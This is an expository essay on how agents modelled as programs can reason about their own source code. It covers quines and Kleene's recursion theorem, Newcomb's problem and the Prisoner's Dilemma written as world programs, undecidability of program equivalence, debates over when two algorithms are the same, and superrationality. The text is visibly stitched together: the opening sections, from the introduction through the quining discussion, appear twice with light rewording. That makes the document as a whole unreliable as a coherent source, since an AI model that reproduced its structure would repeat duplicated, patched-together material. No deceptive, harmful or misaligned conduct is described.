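# How Agents Reason About Their Own Source Code and About Programs Equivalent to It

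## Programs that have access to their own source code

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Researchers in one small branch model the agent as a computer program that can read its own source code. Such an agent may find that the same program, or one that behaves the same way, is also running elsewhere, for example in a machine that predicts its choices or in an opponent copied from it. These researchers study how the agent could establish this and how it should affect the agent's choice.

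The logic goes back to 1938, when Stephen Kleene proved that programs can refer to their own code. Game theorists began studying players that read each other's code in the 1980s, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Much of the decision theory came later, and a good part of it first appeared in online posts from around 2009 and 2010.

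### Agents outside and inside the world

Most formal models put the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game. For him, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He chooses by trying different inputs on the function and keeping the best one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

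Their other character, Emmy, lives in the world she acts on. She has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Because the world is much bigger than she is, it could also contain other copies of her. An *embedded agent* is an agent that, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about.

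The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, the best-known formal ideal of a learning agent, which Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI assigns probabilities to a vast class of environments that programs can generate or approximate, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable and lies outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a copy of AIXI, the true environment is not among those AIXI considers, so proofs of good performance that assume it is no longer apply.

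Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct way to embed AIXI in its environment, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They proved that an adversary could pick a sequence of actions on which this variant never becomes reliably confident about an environment that only echoes back each action. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence, though, and a standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI more favourably. In that version, the agent and environment both have access to the same oracle (an idealised source of answers about what machines will output), which puts them on the same level of computability.

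*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a world and builds an agent inside it. The world's state is spread over many small cells, one local rule updates every cell, and the world can run any algorithm. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid on which each cell turns black or white depending on itself and its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of this world. Some of its cells hold its input, some its output and some its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state.

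Two of their results bear on the contrast between Alexei and Emmy. First, if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the agent's internal state over some number of steps, then the agent is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one that receives partial observations and acts on a separate environment. Alexei's picture is therefore a special case. Second, the agent's capacity is limited by its finite internal state, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour, however it is programmed. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted a setting for machine learning that never stops and do not discuss copies or predictors, but their construction gives "embedded" a precise meaning.

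A much simpler model is enough for decision problems. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev 2010) writes the agent as a function, agent(), that takes no input and returns a number standing for an action. The *world program*, world(), calls agent() one or more times and returns the utility of the outcome. Both functions are deterministic, and the agent can read the source code of both. The agent's goal is to make world() return as high a value as possible.

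Slepnev's model leaves out noise, learning and physics. He concedes that this makes it impractical, but it lets him state a puzzle clearly. The agent has every fact about its situation in the form of code, and lacks only the results of computations it has not yet done. Since agent() is deterministic, it will return exactly one value. In what sense, then, could it return anything else?

### How a program can hold its own code

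The model assumes that the agent has its own source code available as data. Someone could supply the code, but nobody has to, because a program can contain its own text. This seems impossible at first. The program would need to store its text in a string, but the string is part of the text, so it would have to contain itself, and so on.

The way out is to use one string twice. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, *Recursion Theorem*, give this complete Python program, which prints exactly its own two lines:

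```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, with a hole marked %r. The expression s % s fills the hole with a quoted copy of s. (The \n becomes a line break, and the doubled percent sign becomes a single one.) The string is both the template and the text inserted into it, so it never needs to contain a full copy of itself. A program that prints its own source is called a *quine*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

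Printing is only the simplest thing to do with the text. A small change produces a program that stores its own source in a variable and then computes something about it:

```python
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

This program prints 67, the number of characters in its three lines, including line breaks. One could replace the last line with a search for proofs about the program stored in `me`, or with a comparison between `me` and an opponent's source code. The template would have to change to match, but the trick would be the same.

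Kleene's recursion theorem says that this always works. Take any computation M that expects two things, the text of some program and an ordinary input x. Then there is a program Q that, given only x, does what M would do with the text of Q and x. The Waterloo notes build Q out of three parts that run one after the other:

1. The opening part is a pure printer. It writes a fixed string in front of x, namely the code of the other two parts.
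2. The middle part reads that string, works out what the printer for it must look like, and puts the printer's code together with the string. The result is the code of all three parts, that is, of Q.
3. The last part is M, which now finds the text of Q and the input x waiting for it.

The printer plays the role of the string s in the Python example, and the middle part does the work of s % s.

Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives the compact form. Number all programs, and write {z}(x) for the output of program number z on input x. For every computable f there is then a z with

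{z}(x) = f(z, x).

Kleene stated and proved this in the last two lines of a section of a short note. According to Moschovakis, when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he replied that he had "fiddled around" with one of the hypotheses.

The diagonal lemma is a parallel result for formulas of arithmetic, and it yields sentences that refer to themselves. LaVictoire and colleagues informally call both techniques *quining*. Here the word covers any way a program obtains its own source code as data. Quining also allows mutual reference. Demski and Garrabrant use it to let an agent and a universe refer to each other's code, even though the universe contains the agent.

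The same two writers also remark that "An agent can't fit inside its own head". I think this is compatible with a program having access to its own source code, if we are careful about what has to fit. A quine contains its *text*, which is short and does not change. An agent that modelled itself in every detail would also need to represent each state it passes through while running, including the states in which it is doing the modelling.

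## Programs that have access to their own source code

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. One small branch models the agent as a computer program that can read its own source code. Such an agent may find that the same program, or one that behaves the same way, is also running somewhere else, for example in a machine that predicts its choices or in an opponent copied from it. Researchers in this branch study how the agent could establish this and how it should affect the agent's choice.

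The logic goes back to 1938, when Stephen Kleene proved that programs can refer to their own code. In the 1980s, game theorists began to study players that read each other's code, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Much of the decision theory is more recent, and a good part of it first appeared in online posts from around 2009 and 2010.

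### Agents outside and inside the world

Most formal models put the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. For him, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he chooses what to do by trying different inputs to the function and keeping the best one. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to think about himself.

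Their other character, Emmy, lives in the world she acts on. Her choice of action is another fact about that world, and she has no function to feed inputs into. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and she is too small to store an exact model of the world. The world is also so much bigger than Emmy that it could contain copies of her. An *embedded agent* is an agent that, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about.

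The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, the best-known formal ideal of a learning agent, which Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI assigns probabilities to a vast class of environments that programs can generate or approximate, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself lies outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second agent running AIXI, the true environment is not among those AIXI considers, and proofs of good performance that assume it is included no longer apply.

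In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most direct way of placing AIXI inside its environment, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They proved that an adversary could pick a sequence of actions on which this variant never becomes reliably confident about an environment that only echoes back each action. They do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence, and a standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. They think highly of another version, reflective AIXI, in which the agent and environment have access to the same oracle (an idealised source of answers about what machines will output), which puts the two on the same level of computability.

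*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a world and builds an agent inside it. The world's state is spread over many small cells, one local rule updates every cell, and the world can run any algorithm. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid on which each cell turns black or white depending on itself and its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of this world. Some cells hold its input, some its output and some its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state.

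Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some number of steps, the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the agent's internal state, then the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that receives partial observations and acts on a separate environment. Alexei's picture is therefore a special case that holds under this condition. But the agent's capacity can never exceed its finite internal state, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour, however it is programmed. They wanted a setting for machine learning that never stops, and their construction doesn't involve copies or predictors, but it does give "embedded" a precise meaning.

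A much simpler model is enough for decision problems. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev (2010) writes the agent as a function, agent(), that takes no input and returns a number standing for an action. The *world program*, world(), calls agent() one or more times and returns the utility of the outcome. Both functions are deterministic, and the agent can read the source code of both. The agent's goal is to make world() return as high a value as possible.

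The model leaves out noise, learning and physics, and Slepnev concedes that it is impractical, but it lets him state a puzzle clearly. Since agent() is deterministic, it will return exactly one value. The agent has every fact about the situation, in the form of code, and lacks only the results of computations it has not yet done. In what sense could it return any other value?

### How a program can hold its own code

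In this model, the agent has its own source code available as data. Someone could supply the code, but a program can also contain its own text without being given it. This looks impossible at first, because a string that stores the program's whole text is also part of that text, so it would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on.

The way out is to use one string twice. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, *Recursion Theorem*, give this complete Python program, which prints exactly its own two lines:

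```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, with a hole marked %r. The expression s % s fills the hole with a quoted copy of s. (The \n becomes a line break, and the doubled percent sign becomes a single one.) The string is both the template and the text inserted into it, so it never needs to contain a full copy of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source a *quine*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

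Printing is only the simplest thing to do with the text. A small change gives a program that stores its own source in a variable and then computes something about it:

```python
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

This one prints 67, the number of characters in its three lines, including line breaks. The last line could instead search for proofs about the program stored in `me`, or compare `me` with an opponent's source code. The template would have to change to match, but the program would obtain its own source code in the same way.

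Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this always works. Take any computation M that expects two things, the text of some program and an ordinary input x. Then there is a program Q that, given only x, does what M would do with the text of Q and x. The Waterloo notes build Q out of three parts that run one after the other:

1. A printer writes a fixed string in front of x, namely the code of the two parts that follow it.
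2. An assembler reads that string, works out what the printer for it must look like, and joins the printer's code to the code in the string. The result is the full text of Q.
3. M runs, and finds the text of Q and the input x waiting for it.

The printer plays the role of the string s in the Python example, and the assembler does the work of s % s.

Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives the compact form. Number all programs, and write {z}(x) for the output of program number z on input x. For every computable f there is then a z with

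{z}(x) = f(z, x).

Kleene stated and proved this in two lines of a short note. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how one finds such a proof, he replied, perhaps not seriously, that he had just "fiddled around" with one of the hypotheses.

The diagonal lemma is a parallel result for formulas of arithmetic, and it yields sentences that refer to themselves. LaVictoire and colleagues informally call both techniques *quining*. Here the word means any technique by which a program obtains its own source code as data. Quining also allows mutual reference. Demski and Garrabrant use it to let an agent and a universe refer to each other's code, even though the universe contains the agent.

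A program can have access to its own source code even if, as Demski and Garrabrant remark, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". A quine holds its text, which is short and does not change. An agent that modelled itself in every detail would also have to represent each state it passes through while running, including the states in which it is modelling itself.

### Why the agent cannot run itself to find out

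An agent that has its own source code might run it to see what it will choose. In that case, agent() begins by calling agent(), which begins by calling agent() again, and so on. Python stops with an error after about a thousand nested calls. An ideal machine with unlimited memory would run forever.

An agent cannot learn its own output by simulating its complete run step by step, even on a faster computer. Suppose it did this and finished after n steps. The simulated run is the same deterministic program, so it also takes n steps. That leaves no steps for starting the simulation or reading its result, so the agent cannot have finished after n steps. It can simulate the beginning of its run, but this won't give it the output, which is produced at the end.

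Running world() instead leads to the same infinite regress, because world() calls agent(). LaVictoire and colleagues point out that two players who can read each other's code also fall into an infinite regress if each takes the natural approach of simulating the other to see what it does.

No program can correctly predict what every program will do, even by a method smarter than simulation. The Waterloo notes prove this with the recursion theorem. Suppose a program T always correctly reports whether a given program will accept a given input. We can then write a program that obtains its own code by quining, runs T on that code and its own input, and does the opposite of what T predicts. T is wrong about this program, so no such T exists.

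That argument rules out a method that works for all programs, but one can still easily prove the output of many particular programs. A program that consists of the line "return 1" returns 1, and with a few more lines it could prove this about itself. The regress only prevents a program from determining its output by simulating itself until it finishes.

### Two standing examples

Two problems recur throughout the literature, and both turn into short world programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the players are two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the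 other is identical:

```python
def world():
    payoff = {("C", "C"): 2, ("C", "D"): 0,
              ("D", "C"): 3, ("D", "D"): 1}
    mine = agent()
    other = agent()
    return payoff[(mine, other)]
```

The program returns only the payoff of the player in the "mine" position, so the agent does not value what its copy receives.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, involves a predictor and two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take box 2 alone, and is empty if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. In the version below, adapted from Slepnev, the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent. A return value of 1 means "take only box 2", and 2 means "take both":

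```python
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

Each world program calls agent() twice, and a deterministic function without input returns the same value both times. So the Prisoner's Dilemma program can return 2 or 1 but never 3 or 0, and the Newcomb program can return $1,000,000 or $1,000 but never $1,001,000 or nothing. Decision theorists have long disputed whether the agent should take that into account.

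The two classical positions differ over how to evaluate an act. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent choosing it.

Soares and Fallenstein show that neither definition is easy to apply to an embedded program. EDT conditions a probability distribution over ways the world might be on the sentence "the agent takes action a". In a deterministic world, a good enough description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. To apply CDT, one draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and works out what follows. This requires the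 action to be a single point in the graph, but in a real machine the action arises from a great many transistors, and the agent may be running on several machines at once.

A commenter on Slepnev's post raised a cruder method that also avoids the regress. The agent replaces every call to agent() in the world program with the same constant, runs the result, and repeats this for each possible action. It then returns the constant that gave the highest value. The Newcomb program returns $1,000,000 with 1 in both places and $1,000 with 2 in both places. A follower of CDT would object that only one of those calls is the agent's own act, and would replace only that one. The method also has to find the calls. In a variant from *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), the predictor runs agent2(), which has different code but returns whatever agent() returns, so a search of the world program for the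 agent's name or text would miss it.

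## What it can mean for two programs to be the same

The predictor in Newcomb's problem might run agent() itself, agent() with its variables renamed, or a program such as agent2(), which has different code but returns the same value. Each could be called "the same program" as the agent in a different sense, and the agent would have to establish each kind of sameness in a different way.

### From the same text to the same output

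Each row of this table shows two Python programs that take a whole number as input, and the strictest relation that holds between them.

| One program | Another program | Strictest relation that holds |
|---|---|---|
| `def f(n): return n + n` | `def f(n): return n + n` | Textual identity |
| `def f(n): return n + n` | `def f(m): return m + m` | Identity up to renaming and layout |
| `def f(n): return n + n` | `def f(n): return 2 * n` | Provable equivalence |
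| `def f(n): return 1` | `def f(n): return 0 if proves_false(n) else 1` | Extensional equivalence |
| `def f(n): return n + n` | `def f(n): return n * n` | Agreement on the inputs 0 and 2 |

Two programs are *textually identical* if they consist of the same characters. They are identical *up to renaming and layout* if one can be turned into the other by renaming variables consistently and changing spaces, line breaks and comments. A computer can check either relation quickly.

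Two programs are *provably equivalent* in a formal system if the system proves that they return the same output on every input. For example, a program that computes n + n and one that computes 2 × n are provably equivalent in any system that can do basic algebra. Two programs are *extensionally equivalent* if they return the same output on every input, whether or not anyone can prove it. (If one runs forever on some input, the other must too.) Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, calls such programs "logically equivalent".

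The fourth row shows why provable and extensional equivalence differ. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let proves_false(n) check whether the number n encodes a proof in T that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, so both programs return 1 on every input. But proving this in T would amount to proving in T that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger system can prove these two programs equivalent, but we can build a new pair for that system in the same way.

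In many decision problems, it is enough for two programs to agree on the one input at hand. The programs in the last row agree on input 2 but disagree on input 3. Dai also mentions a program that returns only the first bit of the agent's output, which is a weaker but still useful link.

In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) discuss a further relation, which holds when a compiler translates both programs into the same instructions. For example, if the compiler discards redundant checks, the relation holds between a program and a copy with an added line that checks whether 0 equals 0. They also point out that the same text can return different results on two machines that store numbers with different precision. So even identical text guarantees the same output only if the language and the machine are also the same.

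People also ask whether two programs use the same algorithm. This example is a tidied version of one from Sohail and Ali:

```python
def search():
    solutions = []
    for n in range(10**4):
        for x in range(10**4):
            if 2**n - 7 == x**2:
                solutions.append(x)
    return max(solutions)

def direct():
    return 181
```

Both programs return 181, since 181² is 32,761, which is 7 less than 2¹⁵, and no larger x in the range works. But search() tries a hundred million combinations, while direct() returns the answer without searching. Hardly anyone would say they use the same algorithm.

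### No program can check equivalence in every case

An agent cannot have a checker that correctly determines, for every pair of programs, whether they are extensionally equivalent. Such a checker could be used to solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops, and no program can do that.

The halting problem has no general solution because a program could use quining to apply any supposed solution to itself and then do the opposite of what the solution predicts. For the same reason, no program can correctly predict what every program will do.

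Now take a program p that halts on every input, and any program M that takes no input. Build a third program:

```python
def q(x):
    M()
    return p(x)
```

If M halts, q goes on to return p(x) on every input, so q is equivalent to p. If M runs forever, q never returns anything, whereas p always does, so they are not equivalent. A program could therefore determine whether M halts by constructing q from M and p, then running a general equivalence checker on p and q. Since no program can do this for every M, the checker can't exist. The argument also works if p and q take no input.

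The line M() is what programmers call dead code, since q ignores its result. Sohail and Ali consider such calculations superficial changes that one should remove before comparing two programs. Their example is a function that tests whether a² + b² = c² but first adds two factorials for no reason. We can safely delete the factorials because we know that computing them eventually halts, but we may not know whether an arbitrary M does.

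No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, even if both always halt. Let r(n) run M for n steps, then return p(n) + 1 if M has halted by then and p(n) if it hasn't. This program always halts, and it is equivalent to p exactly when M never halts, so a method for deciding equivalence would also solve the halting problem. Testing two such programs on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal any difference, but no amount of testing will confirm that they are equivalent. When there are only finitely many possible inputs and both programs halt on all of them, one can check equivalence by running both on each input.

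In 1953, H. G. Rice proved a much more general result, now called *Rice's theorem*. If a property depends only on what a program returns on which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. The construction of q is enough to prove this. If programs that never halt lack the property, and p is a program that has it, then q has the property exactly when M halts. If programs that never halt have the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

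Rice's theorem applies to the property "returns whatever agent() returns", so an agent cannot have a method that recognises every program equivalent to itself. But the theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text or running time. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program contains the word "return" or halts within a thousand steps.

An agent can still use a checker that is *sound* but *incomplete*, meaning that it is always right when it reports that two programs are equivalent but sometimes gives no answer. A simple one rewrites both programs with standard variable names and layout and compares the results. A more powerful one searches all proofs in a formal system, shortest first, and stops if it finds one showing that the programs are equivalent. Given enough time, it finds every equivalence the system can prove. It could also run both programs on more and more inputs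 and report any disagreement. For the pair with proves_false, it would search forever, because there is neither a proof nor a disagreement to find.

This limitation is weaker than it may seem. Suppose someone hides a copy of the agent inside an emulator (a program that imitates another computer) and renames everything. Comparing the two programs' source code will not reveal the copy, but if the agent can prove that the emulator works correctly, it can prove that the copy returns the same output as the agent itself. If this proof is too hard to find, someone else could supply it, and the agent could check it mechanically.

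### Constant programs that return 1

In the decision problems above, the world programs call programs that take no input. For these *constant programs*, several of the relations coincide. A constant program can be run in only one way, so two that agree on the case at hand are extensionally equivalent. If they both halt, they are also provably equivalent. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) note in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that the record of a finished computation can serve as a proof, even in very weak systems of arithmetic, that the program returns that output.

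So any two constant programs that return 1 are provably equivalent. Suppose agent() thinks about Newcomb's problem for an hour and then returns 1, and always_one() is the single line "return 1". The two are equivalent, just as search() and direct() are. But it would be strange to say that the agent's reasoning has any bearing on what always_one() returns.

The difference matters for the agent's choice. If the predictor runs always_one(), it puts $1,000,000 in box 2 whatever program we use as the agent. The agent gets $1,000,000 by returning 1, and a program that returned 2 would get $1,001,000. Now suppose the predictor runs agent2(), which is agent() with its variables renamed. If we rewrote the agent to return 2 and gave the predictor a renamed copy of the new version, the agent would get only $1,000. Both always_one() and agent2() return the same value as agent(), but there is an arguable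 case for taking one box only when the predictor runs agent2().

Two programs can also be closely linked even if they never return the same output. A program that returns 3 − agent() gives 2 when the agent returns 1, and 1 when the agent returns 2. It is not equivalent to the agent, but a predictor could use it just as well as an equivalent program by filling box 2 whenever it returns 2.

### Whether two programs use the same algorithm

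Since agreement in output is too weak, one might require that two programs also reach their output in the same way. This requires a criterion for when two programs use the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore listed finding one among three "probably pie-in-the-sky" problems for logic in the twenty-first century. He wanted a precise equivalence relation under which two programs in different languages could express the same algorithm, while some programs that compute the same function would express different algorithms.

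Blass and colleagues argue that no such relation exists. They consider only algorithms that are deterministic, do a limited amount of work at each step and do not interact with anything while they run. This restriction strengthens their argument, because a relation that worked for all algorithms would also have to work for these.

Their first example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 1,000 and 1, the modern version needs one division and Euclid's needs 999 subtractions, yet mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm". Another version replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 13 and 8, the ordinary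 remainders are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the distances are 3, 1 and 0. Competent people can disagree about whether these are all the same algorithm.

Translating two programs into the instructions of a very simple machine doesn't settle whether they are the same, because the answer can depend on which machine is chosen. On a Turing machine that writes the number n as n strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so a program that uses division and one that uses repeated subtraction could become the same program.

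Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on what one wants the algorithm for. Suppose we have programs for two functions f and g on strings of text and want to compute f(g(x)). We could compute g(x), store it, and then run f on it. Or we could run f and recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with very little memory has to treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory may consider the difference an implementation detail.

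Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation must be *transitive*, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds the whole pile. Mergesort can therefore be turned into insertion sort by a series of small increases in stack size. Few people would say that a slightly larger stack makes a new algorithm, but many would say that mergesort and insertion sort are different.

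The same thing happens with quicksort, which splits a list around a chosen element. Some versions choose the median of three elements. We can use five elements instead, then seven, and so on until the method needs the median of the whole list, and finding that is practically as hard as sorting the list. Even renaming variables can lead to this problem. If we gradually lengthen the names until each contains the text of *War and Peace*, the computer will have to do a lot of extra work to tell them apart and may crash.

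These series show that the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm" is vague, as "heap of sand" is. We can still draw a precise line for a particular purpose, and Blass and colleagues expect any worthwhile notion to be of this kind. They object to a single line for all purposes.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same", much as mathematicians define a rational number as a class of pairs of integers, with (3, 5) and (6, 10) in the same class. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives the same kind of definition and adds that all programs in a class compute the same function, but different classes may also compute the same function, as mergesort and quicksort do.

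To make this precise, Yanofsky considers only *primitive recursive functions*. One builds programs for these from a few basic operations, such as adding 1, by doing things in sequence, doing them side by side, and repeating them a given number of times. He then lists changes to a program that leave the algorithm the same, such as swapping the order of two unrelated processes, splitting a loop that does two unrelated jobs into two loops, or taking one round out of a loop and performing it separately.

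Grouping programs into Yanofsky's classes gives a tidier mathematical structure. If we join three programs end to end, his notation gives different programs depending on which two we join first. This difference disappears when we work with the classes, which form what mathematicians call a category. But he grants that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision", and that others may choose different rules. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) describes the earlier choice of rules as a single tentative answer.

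Blass and colleagues accept that two programs express the same algorithm if they have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between states. They doubt only that a precise relation could match the ordinary notion of being the same algorithm. Yanofsky doesn't claim that his own relation does, but he slightly misreads them as holding that no two programs are really the same.

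Doubrovinski (2025), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, tries to derive mathematically which relation between programs should count as sameness. He considers *interpreters*, which are computable rules that turn every program into one that computes the same function. A rule that deletes comments is an example. For any two programs that compute the same function, some interpreter turns one into the other, because a rule can swap those two and leave all others unchanged. He therefore also considers the interpreter's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. An interpreter much shorter than the two programs can't store both of them, so it has to use something in their structure.

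At first, he counted two programs as the same if a chain of interpreters, each less complex than either program, led from one to the other. Oddly, two short programs that compute the same function in different ways would then count as different, but putting each inside the same very long program would produce two programs that count as the same, because the long programs allow more complex interpreters. He therefore replaced this equivalence relation with a distance, which depends on the most complex interpreter needed in the easiest chain from one program to the other.

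Doubrovinski proves that this distance has no upper limit among the programs for a given function. If it had one, a finite number of interpreters would be enough to reach all of these programs from any one of them. We could then apply the interpreters in every possible order to list exactly the programs that compute the function, but he shows that no program can produce such a list.

This proof does not carry over to constant programs, because we can list all the constant programs that return 1 by running every program in parallel and writing down each one that returns 1. The distance between such programs is never large. One simple interpreter reads a number from a comment at the top of a program and runs the program for that many steps. If the program has returned a value by then, the interpreter replaces the program with a line that returns that value, and otherwise it changes nothing.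 Another simple interpreter increases the number in the comment by 1. Together they turn any constant program that returns 1 into "return 1", however much reasoning it contained. So Doubrovinski's distance does not separate the agent from always_one() either.

Sohail and Ali take a more practical approach, describing each program by whether its outputs differ from another's on a sample of inputs, how its memory use and running time grow with input size, and which basic operations it uses. They collected 350 Python programs for sorting lists, searching lists and testing for prime numbers. When they automatically grouped the sorting programs by these features, the groups matched the programmers' own labels in 79.1% of cases. This method is useful for finding near-duplicates, but it can't measure growth for a constant program, which has no larger inputs.

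*A Structural Approach to Program Similarity Analysis* (Trujillo, Takahashi and Cardozo) compares programs by the graph of possible paths through their code. The paper notes that searching a list one item at a time has nearly the same structure as finding the list's largest item. It is much less similar in structure to binary search, which finds the same item by repeatedly halving a sorted list. An agent that judged by structure alone could mistake a program that does something else for a copy of itself.

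### Links that one can prove before the output is known

An agent deciding what to do needs to know what the predictor's program will return if the agent returns 1, and what it will return if the agent returns 2. The agent has to find this out before it knows its own output. It doesn't need to know what an algorithm is for this purpose.

The agent can prove that agent() = agent2() without working out what either returns, because the two programs differ only in their variable names. It could prove that agent() = always_one() only after working out that agent() returns 1, and by then it would have nothing left to decide.

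An agent may know a lot about its output without knowing what the output is. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) describes an agent whose action provably equals one of several constants, although the agent cannot prove which one. *Controlling Constant Programs* adds that the agent usually cannot infer whether a statement such as "agent() = 1" is true, but makes it true or false by choosing its action. If the agent has already proved that agent() = agent2(), its choice also determines what agent2() returns.

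This can also work when the two programs are less similar than agent() and agent2(). *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) considers a predictor with basically the same source code as the agent but much less computing power. The predictor takes both boxes if it cannot prove within its limits that taking one box is better. If the agent starts with short proof searches and gradually extends them, it should be able to prove quite early that the predictor returns the same value as it does.

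Using the same algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a link. If agent2() ranked its options by mergesort and agent() by quicksort, the agent could prove that both sort correctly and therefore produce equal outputs. But two runs of one algorithm with different inputs or time limits may return different outputs.

Whether there is a useful link also depends on who is reasoning. An observer who has already seen agent() return 1 can prove that it equals both agent2() and always_one(), and may find the proof for always_one() easier.

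## Why a copy's choice might bear on one's own

An agent that has proved another program returns the same value as it does must still decide how to use this fact. The simplest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two runs of one deterministic program. People argued about a human version of this case long before anyone wrote it as a program.

### Superrationality

In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they play it only once. LaVictoire and colleagues quote a version of the argument that Howard published in 1988. One player notices that the other is very similar and in the same situation, and concludes that they will make the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. Since both do better if they cooperate than if they defect, both should cooperate.

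Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality* in 1985. He thought it required only that two players know they have similar cognitive aptitudes, a claim few decision theorists accept.

In 1987, Ken Binmore objected to assuming that one's opponents reason as one does. He thought a rational player should also be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes. Otherwise the player is like the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, and explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

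This is a good objection to Hofstadter, since two clever people may well reason differently. But it doesn't apply when the opponent is a second run of the same program, because the similarity is then part of the description of the case. For two such runs, the argument for cooperating goes as follows:

1. Both runs have the same deterministic code and the same input.
2. So both runs return the same output.
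3. The agent should evaluate each act on the supposition that the other run's output matches it.
4. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate.

Step 1 describes the case, and step 2 follows from it if the hardware works. Step 4 follows from step 3 by arithmetic, so the dispute is about step 3, which I will call the *matching premise*.

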